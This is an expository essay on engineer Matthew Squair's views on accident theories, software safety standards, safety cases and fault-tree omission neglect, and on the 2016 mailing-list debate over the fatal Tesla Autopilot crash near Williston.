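# Matthew Squair on accident theory, autonomy and machine learning

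## Squair and the accident theories behind the debate

Matthew Squair is an Australian engineer who writes on system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine and the people around it could cause harm and tries to remove or contain them. He is a member of Engineers Australia and a chartered professional engineer (MIEAust CPEng). He has written conference papers, including one from 2005 on software safety standards, and runs a site called Critical Uncertainties. He also argues in public on the System Safety mailing list, which Ladkin (2012) announced from Bielefeld University in *The Bielefeld List*, with about 150 initial members.

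Three accounts of why complex systems have accidents are well known in this field, and they conflict. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, held that certain systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. A group of researchers at Berkeley answered that some organisations run such systems for decades with very few accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who posts on the same mailing list as Squair, thinks both sides misunderstand what an accident is.

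### Perrow and the normal accident

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A normal accident, or system accident, arises when several failures interact in a way the designers did not foresee. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them inevitable, not because they happen often. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells the example that opens the book. On the morning of an interview, someone breaks a coffee pot, leaves the car keys behind a locked door, finds that the neighbour's car will not run either, and cannot take a bus because of a strike. Each failure was trivial and had a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way these parts of the system were connected.

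Two properties decide whether a system is prone to this. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. Suppose one heater in a chemical plant warms the gas in a tank and also soaks up spare heat from a reactor. If it fails, the tank gets too cold and the reactor too hot at the same moment, and someone watching only the tank has no idea why. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in. A reactor core goes on making heat whether or not the staff have finished thinking, while a university can always postpone an exam. Perrow crossed the two properties in a chart and placed industries in its four cells:

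| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, railways, power grids | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | universities, research firms, mining |

Perrow expects normal accidents in the top right cell partly because failures there interact out of sight, so operators face events that are "incomprehensible for some critical period of time" while tight coupling lets the damage spread. An Ohio University *Book Review* of his work adds that operators who step in on a wrong guess are likely to make things worse. Tight coupling also requires drilled, centralised responses, since nobody has time to debate, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is going on. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both at once.

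*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on the theory, makes the fair but minor objection that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cannot produce an accident unless something goes wrong first. Perrow would hardly deny this, but he argues that something always goes wrong in a plant with thousands of parts.

Three Mile Island shows how a few small faults can combine into an accident. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but their water couldn't reach the generators because maintenance workers had left two valves shut. A repair tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. With nothing to carry the heat away, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened, then stuck. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. The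 light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Coolant escaped for more than two hours.

Other pumps automatically forced fresh water into the circuit, but the operators cut them back. Their training had taught them to fear overfilling the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the circuit under pressure, and its gauge showed the water level rising. The decision looks irrational in hindsight because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was raising the level, and about half the core melted.

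The reactor's manufacturer blamed the operators, but Perrow thought this was wrong. One instrument indicated too much water and another too little, more than a hundred alarms were going off, and the panel showed a closed valve. The operators responded sensibly to the accident they believed they were having, and calling that "operator error" judges them by knowledge of the plant that nobody had at the time.

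An earlier incident complicates Perrow's account. In September 1977, the same sort of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the water for the same reason. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached Three Mile Island. At least part of this "unforeseeable" interaction had therefore happened eighteen months earlier, and one could as easily classify the accident as a failure to pass on bad news.

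Perrow argues that each safety device added to prevent such accidents is also one more part, with its own ways of failing and its own hidden links to the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the designers had added metal plates to make a meltdown less dangerous. In 1966 one plate came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Backups can also share a weakness. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps, power and fluid, and its makers thought losing all three was impossible. In 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of one DC-10 burst, and the debris disabled all three systems.

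### The high-reliability reply

The Berkeley researchers instead studied organisations that would have been expected to have disasters but had not. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s, and Karl Weick soon joined them, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They used the term "high-reliability organisation" for one that runs a hazardous technology with very few accidents, and they credited its record to how it works. Their evidence came from fieldwork, chiefly on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a power utility.

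They found much redundancy, and it seemed to help. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. Crews trained constantly. The lowest-ranking seaman on the deck could abort a landing. This directly answers Perrow's puzzle about orders, because the Navy keeps its chain of command for ordinary business, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. The organisations also treated small errors as useful information. Weick and his colleagues tell of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found it, and the next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

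The 1985 loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant offers evidence both for and against the high-reliability school. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, drawing on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, recounts that the plant's relief valve cycled three times and then stuck open, just as at Three Mile Island. Two operators ran down several levels to locked basement rooms, breaking a rule against running, and restarted the emergency pumps by hand. This is an excellent example of the front-line improvisation that the school emphasizes. But the plant had already had a warning in 1977, and the same type of failure recurred six years after the Three Mile Island meltdown.

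### Leveson's control model

Leveson thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents come from things breaking. Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem and accidents as the result of inadequate control. She presents it at book length in *Engineering a Safer World*. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest comparison with the older schools.

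The basic unit is a loop in which a controller, either a person or a computer, sends commands to a physical process, and sensors send back information about what the process is doing. To choose the next command, the controller needs a model of the process's current state and how it will respond. The controller's job is to enforce safety constraints, the conditions that keep the system out of dangerous states. Air traffic control, for instance, must keep a minimum distance between aircraft. There are further loops above each loop. Managers control operators through procedures and budgets, regulators control companies, and legislatures control regulators. Reports should travel back up at each step.

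An accident happens when this structure fails to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed the relief valve was shut because they mistook feedback showing the command sent to the valve for feedback showing its actual position.

But an accident can happen without anything breaking, and the favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during descent, the leg sensors gave off a brief spurious signal, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had learned from the specification that such a signal would mean touchdown, so their program shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs worked, and the software and engines met their requirements, so each part would have passed a check on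 its own.

This is why Leveson and colleagues insist that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. They note that plants of Chernobyl's design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years, which makes them very reliable. A chemical works that never misses a delivery while it poisons its neighbours is also reliable but unsafe. A plant that is never built is safe but unreliable, since it harms no one and produces nothing. Leveson was still making the distinction a decade later in *Safety III* (2020).

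### Where the three schools collide

Leveson's group accepts Perrow's insight that engineers cannot fully anticipate what a complex system will do, but rejects his chart. They argue that if it were right, the industries in the dangerous cell would have the worst safety records. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is remarkably safe, while mining, which Perrow rated as loosely coupled, has a terrible record. They think Perrow should have sorted designs rather than whole industries, because two power stations can differ greatly in how tightly their parts depend on one another, and engineers choose much of that. Spacecraft designers, for example, deliberately keep coupling loose. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have guessed an industry's complexity from its accident record, which would make the scheme circular.

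They also think his pessimism rests too heavily on redundancy. He is right that backups add complexity, but backups are among the weakest tools a safety engineer has. An engineer can instead replace a toxic material with a harmless one, or remove a dependency, and end up with a simpler system.

Their case against the high-reliability school is harder to answer.

The Berkeley researchers picked organisations because they had good records, then credited the practices they saw there without checking whether organisations with bad records did the same things. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini described people who knew almost everything technical about their work and whose technology hardly changed. Few firms meet either condition. On a peacetime carrier, landing aircraft safely is nearly the whole job, so nobody has to trade safety against a delivery date. By contrast, before the loss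 of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA's shuttle staff received screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

Even the seaman who can abort a carrier landing is a special case. His decision to abort can only make the system safer, because the sky around a carrier is mostly empty. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and neither the pilot nor any single controller may have the information to foresee this. Leveson's group acknowledges one striking success, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to a failure of hull integrity. But SUBSAFE covers a narrow set of hazards, and the Navy does not have to worry about competitors.

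Perrow's defenders have some good replies. Accidents can be inevitable but rare, so a low accident rate does not refute him. He put chemical plants in the dangerous cell, which answers the complaint that manufacturing includes dangerous refineries and chemical plants. He also weighed catastrophic potential separately when recommending which technologies to abandon. He later advised designers to split systems into units joined by monitored links, which is close to what Leveson wants. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in 1988, to defend the idea of unavoidable accidents on different grounds. Engineers' tests and theories always rest on assumptions, and some of these will prove false only in service.

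The first of these replies makes Perrow's theory very hard to disprove. He did once risk a prediction. According to Princeton University Press' page for *Normal Accidents*, he considered the Y2K computer problem the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time, but 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. If the huge repair effort explains this, then people averted a normal accident by working hard at it, which is roughly what his critics had said they could do.

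STAMP has a similar weakness. Its definition of control includes policies, shared values and organisational culture, which is so broad that almost any accident will look like inadequate control afterwards. The evidence that the method works comes largely from its developers' own applications of it. In their model of NASA's exploration programme, for instance, pushing to speed up development saved less than 2% of the schedule and badly harmed safety. That is a useful warning to a manager, but it comes from a simulation and does not show that STAMP has prevented accidents. The better case for STAMP is practical, since it gives engineers something to look for before an accident, including in systems where every part works.

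No theory has clearly won this debate. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) says that newer theories have superseded Perrow's, but it also cites a 2013 paper by Andrew Hopkins that criticises the high-reliability school and its successor, resilience engineering.

### What Squair has written about the theories

Squair comes closest to taking a side on Leveson's work. In July 2014 members of the mailing list discussed a report by her team comparing STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, with ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's established guide to safety assessment. The team reanalysed the guide's example, an aircraft wheel brake system, and reported that STPA found hazards the older process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

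Squair (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, thought the comparison was not quite fair. Other engineers had found problems with that worked example as far back as 1999, and he did not think it served the standard well. A better example might have narrowed the gap. He agreed with Leveson on the larger point, calling the report "spot on" about the guide's focus on failure and quoting two passages from the guide to show it. He added that the focus had historical, industry and regulatory reasons, but he did not say that STPA would solve the problem. Earlier that year, Squair (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, had also ended up siding with her against safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

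Squair comes closest to the high-reliability school in *Safety Culture*, a post from December 2017. Squair (2017) borrowed Weick's idea that organisations define themselves as much by what they ignore as by what they attend to, and used it to explain why some suppliers care about the safety of their "product" but ignore the people who will operate it. He also observed that products tend to mirror the structure of the organisation that makes them, so a company divided strictly by function will struggle with problems that cut across departments, such as safety. This resembles Leveson's thinking, though Squair does not credit her. He offered these points as observations from the field and did not discuss carriers, redundancy or whether good organisation can prevent system accidents. He does not name Perrow in any of the three posts.

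## Software standards and safety cases, 2005 to 2014

Squair criticised how engineers justify the safety of software well before he joined the argument over safety cases. Software safety is hard to justify because programs don't wear out. An engineer can run a few hundred pumps until they break and estimate how often similar pumps will fail. A program's dangers come from its design, and it may work perfectly through years of testing until particular conditions make it fail. Most industries have therefore resorted to standards for how developers should work, which require more reviews and tests when the possible harm is worse.

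### What following a standard proves

In *Issues in the Application of Software Safety Standards*, Squair (2005) examined eight standards, including DO-178B for aircraft software, IEC 61508 for industrial control systems, and defence standards from Britain, the United States and Australia. He observed that people in the field usually treat such standards as essential and rarely ask how well they work.

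A developer who has done everything in the standard will want to conclude that the software is safe. This argument is inductive, so its premises can all be true and its conclusion still false. Squair considered it weak and thought that naive users of the standards rely on it too much. As a made-up example, suppose a safe program has a 99% chance of finishing the process with clean paperwork and an unsafe program has a 95% chance. Someone who initially thinks the program is as likely to be safe as unsafe should, after seeing clean paperwork, be only about 51% confident that it is safe.

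Other engineers shared the worry. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly report that a recent conference paper had questioned the usual assumption that software built to a more demanding level of a standard will have fewer critical failures. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) wanted an assessor to be able to determine compliance objectively and society to get some assurance from the result. It is hard to achieve both, because anyone can check that a review took place, but it is much harder to check that the reviewers would have noticed a fatal mistake.

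Squair next complained that the standards put too little emphasis on wrong requirements, even though engineers already knew these were a major cause of software accidents. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, met its requirements but shut off the engines in mid-air.

Later evidence from aviation supports him. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, which checks that a program meets its specification and safety requirements. They attribute all such failures to requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor was faulty, a hazard nobody had properly dealt with.

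The same record is also fairly good evidence for the standards. Verification in aviation consists mainly of code reviews, testing and automated checks of the code, which Bloomfield and Rushby call slow, expensive and quite elementary, but it has worked. So the inductive argument that Squair called weak seems to work well for the narrow question of whether a program matches its specification, at least in an industry with decades of practice. The share of accidents blamed on requirements also depends partly on how investigators count, because after almost any accident they can write down a requirement that would have prevented it.

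Squair also thought that most of the standards define a process rather than record lessons learned, which makes them poor records of the state of the art. He contrasted them with the safety standards of other engineering disciplines. A boiler code that specifies wall thickness, for instance, passes on much more of what engineers learned from earlier explosions than an instruction to hold a design review does.

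The following year he gave a paper on software architecture and MIL-STD-1760, the US military standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and its weapons. The paper appears in Cant's *Safety Critical Systems and Software 2006* (2007).

### The argument over safety cases

If following a process is weak evidence of safety, one alternative is to make developers argue their case from evidence about the product itself. Britain's offshore oil industry took this approach after the Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Miller, who became a safety engineer in that industry in the 1980s, recalls that the job then consisted largely of complying with prescriptive rules. After the Cullen Inquiry, new laws set goals instead. Engineers had to demonstrate that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, and they needed the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive,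 to accept their safety case.

In February 2014, Squair joined an exchange about whether other countries should copy this. It began when Peter Ladkin sent the mailing list a newspaper article by the chair of the US Chemical Safety Board, who pointed to Europe as having about a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. Martyn Thomas, a non-executive director of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, suggested that the American chemical industry might benefit from the British arrangement, in which companies work to goals and the regulator has its own research laboratory. Governments in the Far East and the Middle East were already asking about it.

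Leveson was unimpressed by the statistics, replying that Britain's exceptional safety record was at least a century older than its safety cases and that the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme had one of the best records anywhere without using them. She also distrusted some of the American companies that had taken up the idea. Officials, company lawyers and engineers had called her about her paper against safety cases, and she had come to think that these firms saw a way to avoid the rigorous hazard analysis that existing rules required. She said this was only her personal experience.

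Tracy White found the worry confusing. White worked under a regulator, and the safety case was the main way to communicate with that regulator. It covered hazard identification and compliance with standards, so it replaced neither.

Les Chambers had written a safety case for the environmental control system of an underground railway in Asia, a three-year project with 50 people. The applicable standards prescribed both a detailed process and a safety case. Chambers's document set out what the team had planned, what it had done and where the evidence was, with most of the detail in a separate hazard log. At the end, Chambers went through the log to confirm that the team had dealt with every hazard. The rail authority was delighted, and Chambers thought the exercise had also stopped people from losing track as staff came and went.

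Squair clarified some of this disagreement by distinguishing a report of what a team found and did from a document that argues "we think the system is safe because X". He expected most of the list to recognise only the second, a formal argument addressed to someone else, as a safety case. Leveson said more bluntly that everyone writes a final report and that it needs no special name. Chambers's good experience was with a document that was mostly a report, so it doesn't tell us much about whether arguments for safety are trustworthy. It does suggest that many documents called safety cases are harmless or useful, and that Squair's criticism does not apply to them.

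Squair admitted that he had "yo-yoed" on safety cases before deciding against them, partly because he thought they were advocacy. He traced this to the Piper Alpha inquiry and the proposal that companies develop safety cases like business cases, which are written by people who want a project to go ahead. He asked why nobody had changed the name to "risk case", as a later inquiry had suggested, and took the continued use of "safety" as a sign of advocacy.

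That inquiry concerned a Royal Air Force Nimrod. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts how leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe as the aircraft flew over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but its authors had missed the danger.

The history of the name is the weakest part of Squair's argument. The company that writes a safety case would also write a risk case, and would have the same reasons to want approval. Advocacy is also tolerable when somebody competent argues the other side, as in court. Squair's proposals suggest that he saw this. He would have more faith in safety cases if they had to face "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if the author had to argue that the system was unsafe. He wrote that a safety case shows at most that a system's safety is a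 reasonable hypothesis, which people should challenge with independent methods and evidence before they accept it.

One of Leveson's main objections to safety cases was confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes. Her preferred remedy was a prescribed process. Chambers objected that developers can choose which facts they present to a regulator under any regime, and asked for a real case in which prescription had reduced the bias. Leveson gave no case, but replied that a developer who must follow a specified process cannot select favourable evidence. She added that others on the list were ignoring her doubts about whether the US government could find regulators able to evaluate safety-case arguments, or pay for enough of them. In the same message she pointed to her paper and left the discussion.

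Chambers had the stronger argument about bias, and Squair's 2005 paper helps explain why. Perfect paperwork for a review shows little about whether the reviewers looked hard. Leveson's point about regulators is harder to dismiss, because Squair's scheme depends on hostile review, which takes a great deal of skilled labour.

### The fault-tree experiments

Squair's other reason was omission neglect, the tendency to overlook what a list, diagram or argument leaves out. His evidence came from experiments on fault trees, which are diagrams that start from a failure and branch down into its possible causes. Engineers had relied on fault trees in a large American study of reactor safety in the 1970s, and psychologists wanted to know whether people notice when branches are missing.

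Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published *Fault Trees* in 1978 (reprinted in 2012). Their 1980 paper *Facts vs. Fears* describes its main experiment. The researchers gave three groups of college students a tree showing why a car might fail to start. One group's tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The other two groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. One lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and the other lacked those for the battery, the fuel and other engine problems. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by a car that wouldn't start belonged to each branch.

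Students with the full tree put 7.8 of every 100 delays under "other" and 39 under starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 under "other". They put only about 16 there, double the original figure, and assigned most of the missing delays to the causes they were shown. A second study found the same thing, and people with a pruned tree also thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. This is alarming for anyone who uses such a diagram to judge a reactor, because leaving out causes made the whole system look safer.

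The experimenters then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics did almost as badly as the students.

Later research softens this a little. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a comparison of experts and laymen, reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, meaning that causes that are out of sight don't come to mind. Ambiguity also contributed, because people can be unsure which branch a cause belongs to. For example, someone may think of a bad starter motor but file it under "battery". Squair also cited follow-up work by Silvera from the 2000s as support for the effect.

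### From fault trees to safety cases

None of these experiments used a safety case. Squair wrote that he saw "no reason" why goal structuring notation should be immune to the same problem. This notation is a common way of drawing a safety case, with a main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. His expectation was reasonable, since the notation clearly resembles a fault tree, but the experiments had not tested it.

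Patrick Graydon, another member of the list, criticized this step. The subjects had used the trees as an aid to another task, and nobody had told them to check the trees as a regulator or independent assessor would. Graydon added that developers also present information to regulators under prescriptive rules, so the experiments could not show that safety cases let through more bad systems than those rules do. He called the evidence "so weak as to be useless" and wanted a systematic study.

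Squair replied the next day that the experimenters had asked experts to review the tree, and that even they could not appreciate how much was missing. This overstates what the mechanics did. They took part in a repeat of a study that had introduced the chart to students as something to help them think, then asked for estimates. Nobody asked the mechanics to list what the tree lacked. Graydon was right about the task, and it's easy to believe that an assessor with weeks to spend and a duty to find gaps would find more of them. For example, a committee that reviewed the reactor study said, "we are certain that the error bands are understated."

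Squair had better evidence from real safety cases. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease had reviewed three for faulty reasoning and found omitted evidence in all three. A case for European airspace left out how geographical areas might interact. In a case for a repository in Opalinus clay, the scenarios had been selected by expert judgement, and no evidence was kept of the rejected ones. All three cases had been published, and Squair presumed that regulators had approved them.

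However, in the third case, which covered a plan to fly aircraft closer together vertically, two reviewers identified 29 fallacies between them in the diagrams, and only one was an omission of key evidence. Only one of the reviewers noticed it. Omissions may be rare or may be hard to see, and counting only the ones reviewers noticed does not show which.

Squair's suspicion of safety cases is well founded, but his evidence doesn't show that they are worse than prescriptive standards. A prescriptive standard is also a list, and the people who follow it can forget what it leaves out. Squair more or less conceded this when Graydon pressed him on the comparison. He preferred to ask how likely it is, under either regime, that "we don't know that we have a problem".

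Graydon also asked how one would argue that a system is unsafe. To show that there are no Ferraris in a bedroom, one lists every space big enough to hold a Ferrari and reports having looked there. A search for reasons why a plant is unsafe would end in the same kind of list, which looks a lot like an ordinary safety case. Squair answered with Karl Popper's view that science advances by disconfirming evidence. He also suggested that a company could appoint a red team to find weaknesses, and that testers could try to break the system whether or not the test was reasonable. These are good ways to find problems, but they don't establish when a regulator should stop looking and approve the system.

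### Writing the doubts down

Bloomfield and Rushby offer an answer to that question and apply it to artificial intelligence. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they now recommend assurance cases, which can cover properties besides safety. They accept much of Squair's diagnosis without mentioning him, since they name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in this kind of work.

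Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the author to record doubts, called defeaters, in the safety case. A defeater can attach to any claim or piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, the author must refute each defeater with a further argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Later reviewers can check whether someone has already considered their objection. An author can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, which is close to what Squair asked for in 2014. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a use for counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion.

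They are stricter about logic too. The smaller claims under a larger one should together guarantee it, and when an author splits a claim into parts, a separate claim must state that the parts cover the whole. In the car experiment, someone would have had to defend the claim that three branches and "other" were an adequate list. The author must also ask how much the evidence adds to prior belief and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well, a test that the clean paperwork above failed.

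This is a real improvement, but omission neglect is still a problem because a defeater records a doubt that somebody had. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be strong enough that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the verdict, but the fault-tree experiments showed that people's ability to conceive of what might be missing is unreliable. Their method makes it harder to hide a known doubt. It probably helps less with a hazard nobody has thought of, so it still needs outsiders who think differently from the authors.

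AI makes this more pressing. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules, and engineers do not understand in detail how it works. They must therefore test it from the outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such testing, including red-teaming, gives very low confidence. They use "red-teaming" to mean attempts to make an AI model misbehave, whereas Squair wanted a team to find weaknesses in a whole system.

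## Tesla's Autopilot and the lessons of older automation, 2016

In October 2015 Tesla sent its Model S cars a software update that let them steer, change lanes and control their own speed. The company named it Autopilot and warned that it did not make the car autonomous. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla’s Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) reported that within a week some owners had taken their hands off the wheel to test what the car could do. Squair and others on the mailing list argued about Autopilot in July 2016, after news that a driver had died using it.

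### The crash near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off the roof and killed him.

The car would brake automatically only if its camera and radar both detected a target. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their backs, so it did not treat the side of a trailer as a target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explained this in its *ODI Resume* (2017). It surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found none whose automatic braking was designed for crossing traffic. It found no defect because everything had worked as designed.

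That left Brown to notice the truck, which NHTSA thought he could have seen for at least seven seconds. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of what he was doing. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The board blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and on Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also thought Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and ignore Tesla's warnings.

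For example, according to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways that cars enter and leave by ramps, but this highway had ordinary junctions. The software already looked up what class of road the car was on, but it classed this one as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph.

### Chambers and Ellims

Les Chambers, who had defended safety cases on the list in 2014, started the argument on 14 July. A magazine article had mentioned that Autopilot was in "a public beta phase". A beta is normally an unfinished program that a company releases so that users will find its faults, and Chambers was appalled that anyone would do this with a car. Chambers wrote that any experienced automation engineer knows it is stupid to depend on a person to behave rationally in an emergency.

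Ellims (2016), in *a public beta phase*, answered that nobody on the list could see how Tesla developed or tested its software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that the word "beta" did not have its usual meaning and was meant to stop drivers from getting comfortable.

Chambers (2016), in *a public beta phase*, made the objection more precise, arguing that automation that can't finish its job must hand over smoothly to a person. If the driver has a split second to grab the wheel or die, the car is unfit for untrained people, though Formula One drivers might manage. Chambers compared asking owners to be careful to asking a gambler to gamble responsibly. Chambers also wanted engineers to rely on the judgement they had built up over fifty years of automation rather than wait for accident statistics, which arrive only after people have died.

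Ellims thought judgement had limits when applied to something new, and gave Boeing's trouble with lithium batteries in the Dreamliner as an example. In 2014, 32,675 people died on American roads. If automated cars prevented half of the fatal accidents but caused another 10%, they would save about 12,800 lives a year. Ellims called this a 30% reduction, but it is 40%. Ellims still expected companies to analyse hazards rigorously and follow best practice where they could.

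Chambers and Ellims disagreed less than the capital letters suggest, because Chambers was attacking one design while Ellims was defending automated driving in general. Tesla could have kept the automatic steering and prevented it from running on unsuitable roads, so the lives it might save do not excuse deaths that a better design would have prevented.

Chambers's description doesn't quite fit the Williston crash, though. The car never prompted Brown to take over, because it had not recognised the truck. He also had several seconds to react, and Ladkin told the list that people need only one or two. Brown's difficulty was staying attentive when the car seemed able to drive without him. Chambers's point about split-second rescues applies better to the other Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed, most of which left the driver less than three seconds to react.

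### Squair's two messages

In a short piece dated 14 July, *a public beta phase*, Squair (2016) wrote that calling Tesla's system an "autopilot" instead of "driver assist" was probably a mistake, but that calling it "beta" was probably a good idea because it might make people cautious. He linked this to risk homeostasis, the theory that people accept a certain level of risk and behave more dangerously when they feel safer. Someone with a spike sticking out of the steering wheel towards their chest would presumably drive very gently, and Squair joked that Tesla was trying to fit a virtual one.

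The warnings don't seem to have been a strong deterrent. Tesla said it told drivers before they switched Autopilot on that the technology was still in a test phase, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving*. A reminder to keep both hands on the wheel also appeared every time the steering feature started, but Brown hardly touched the wheel. His case can't show that the warnings failed to influence other drivers, but owners probably learned more about Autopilot from hours of uneventful driving than from the word "beta".

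In a longer message on 20 July, Squair saw a conflict between a personal or professional view of risk, which he associated with Chambers, and a societal view, which he associated with Ellims. An individual can reasonably worry about whether Tesla is being diligent. But from society's point of view, Squair wrote, this sort of technology "actually reduces the overall death rate", which makes it a qualified "good thing". No safety system is perfect. Smoke detectors sometimes fail, and he thought that anyone who banned them for it would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given a cause with the probability of the cause given the evidence. For instance, we can't infer from a dead smoke detector in a burnt house how many people other detectors have woken.

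The comparison leaves out the important fact that Autopilot changes what a driver does for the whole journey, while a smoke detector does little to change how people behave around fire.

Squair did not want to let Tesla off lightly. He called aviation a classic example of how automating an operator's tasks can radically change the operator's role, with profound consequences, and suggested that perhaps Tesla should be "reading the history books". He did not go into that history in the message, but the basic difficulty is that a pilot who used to fly the aircraft now supervises a machine that flies it, and has to stay ready for a problem that hardly ever comes. Airline pilots get training for this, whereas a Tesla owner got a manual and some messages on a screen.

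The message also linked to Squair's 2 July post, "Tesla's autopilot and automation surprises". An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect or understand. NHTSA found apparent examples among Autopilot crashes in which drivers had tried to start the system or had accidentally overridden it, and then seemed confused about whether it was on. The Williston crash is harder to classify, because Brown presumably expected the car to deal with whatever was ahead, but nothing in its data suggests that he had time to be surprised.

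Squair's best point was that the rail industry had a lot of experience, most of it unhappy, with "naive" vigilance systems that do not achieve what their designers want. A vigilance device makes a train driver press a button or pedal every so often, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. But a response doesn't show that the driver is paying attention, because with practice people can press a button while thinking about something else.

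Autopilot had much the same device. It measured small twisting forces on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough to register. Above 45 mph, the first message to hold the wheel appeared after one to five minutes. If the driver ignored it, the system chimed, then chimed more loudly, and eventually stopped the car. Touching the wheel at any stage reset the sequence.

The NTSB's data from Brown's last trip, published a year after Squair's message, seem to show the problem Squair described. The car displayed its warning seven times. Six times Brown waited for the first chime, but he always responded before the second. He touched the wheel seven times, each time after an alert, for three or four seconds on average. He had learned how to keep the device quiet, and it could not detect that he was not watching the road.

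Squair wrote that only a "small cadre" of users were apparently "flat-hatting", pilots' slang for reckless low flying. He ended by suggesting that perhaps the simplest solution was for Tesla to find these people and take the feature away with a software update, a traditional response to extreme violations of procedure.

### Did the technology reduce deaths?

Squair gave no evidence that this sort of technology was already reducing deaths, and Ellims had only written about what would follow if it did. Three days earlier Thomas (2016), in *a public beta phase*, had recommended a report on this kind of claim. In that report, from April, the research organisation RAND asked how many miles an autonomous car would have to drive to demonstrate that it was safe.

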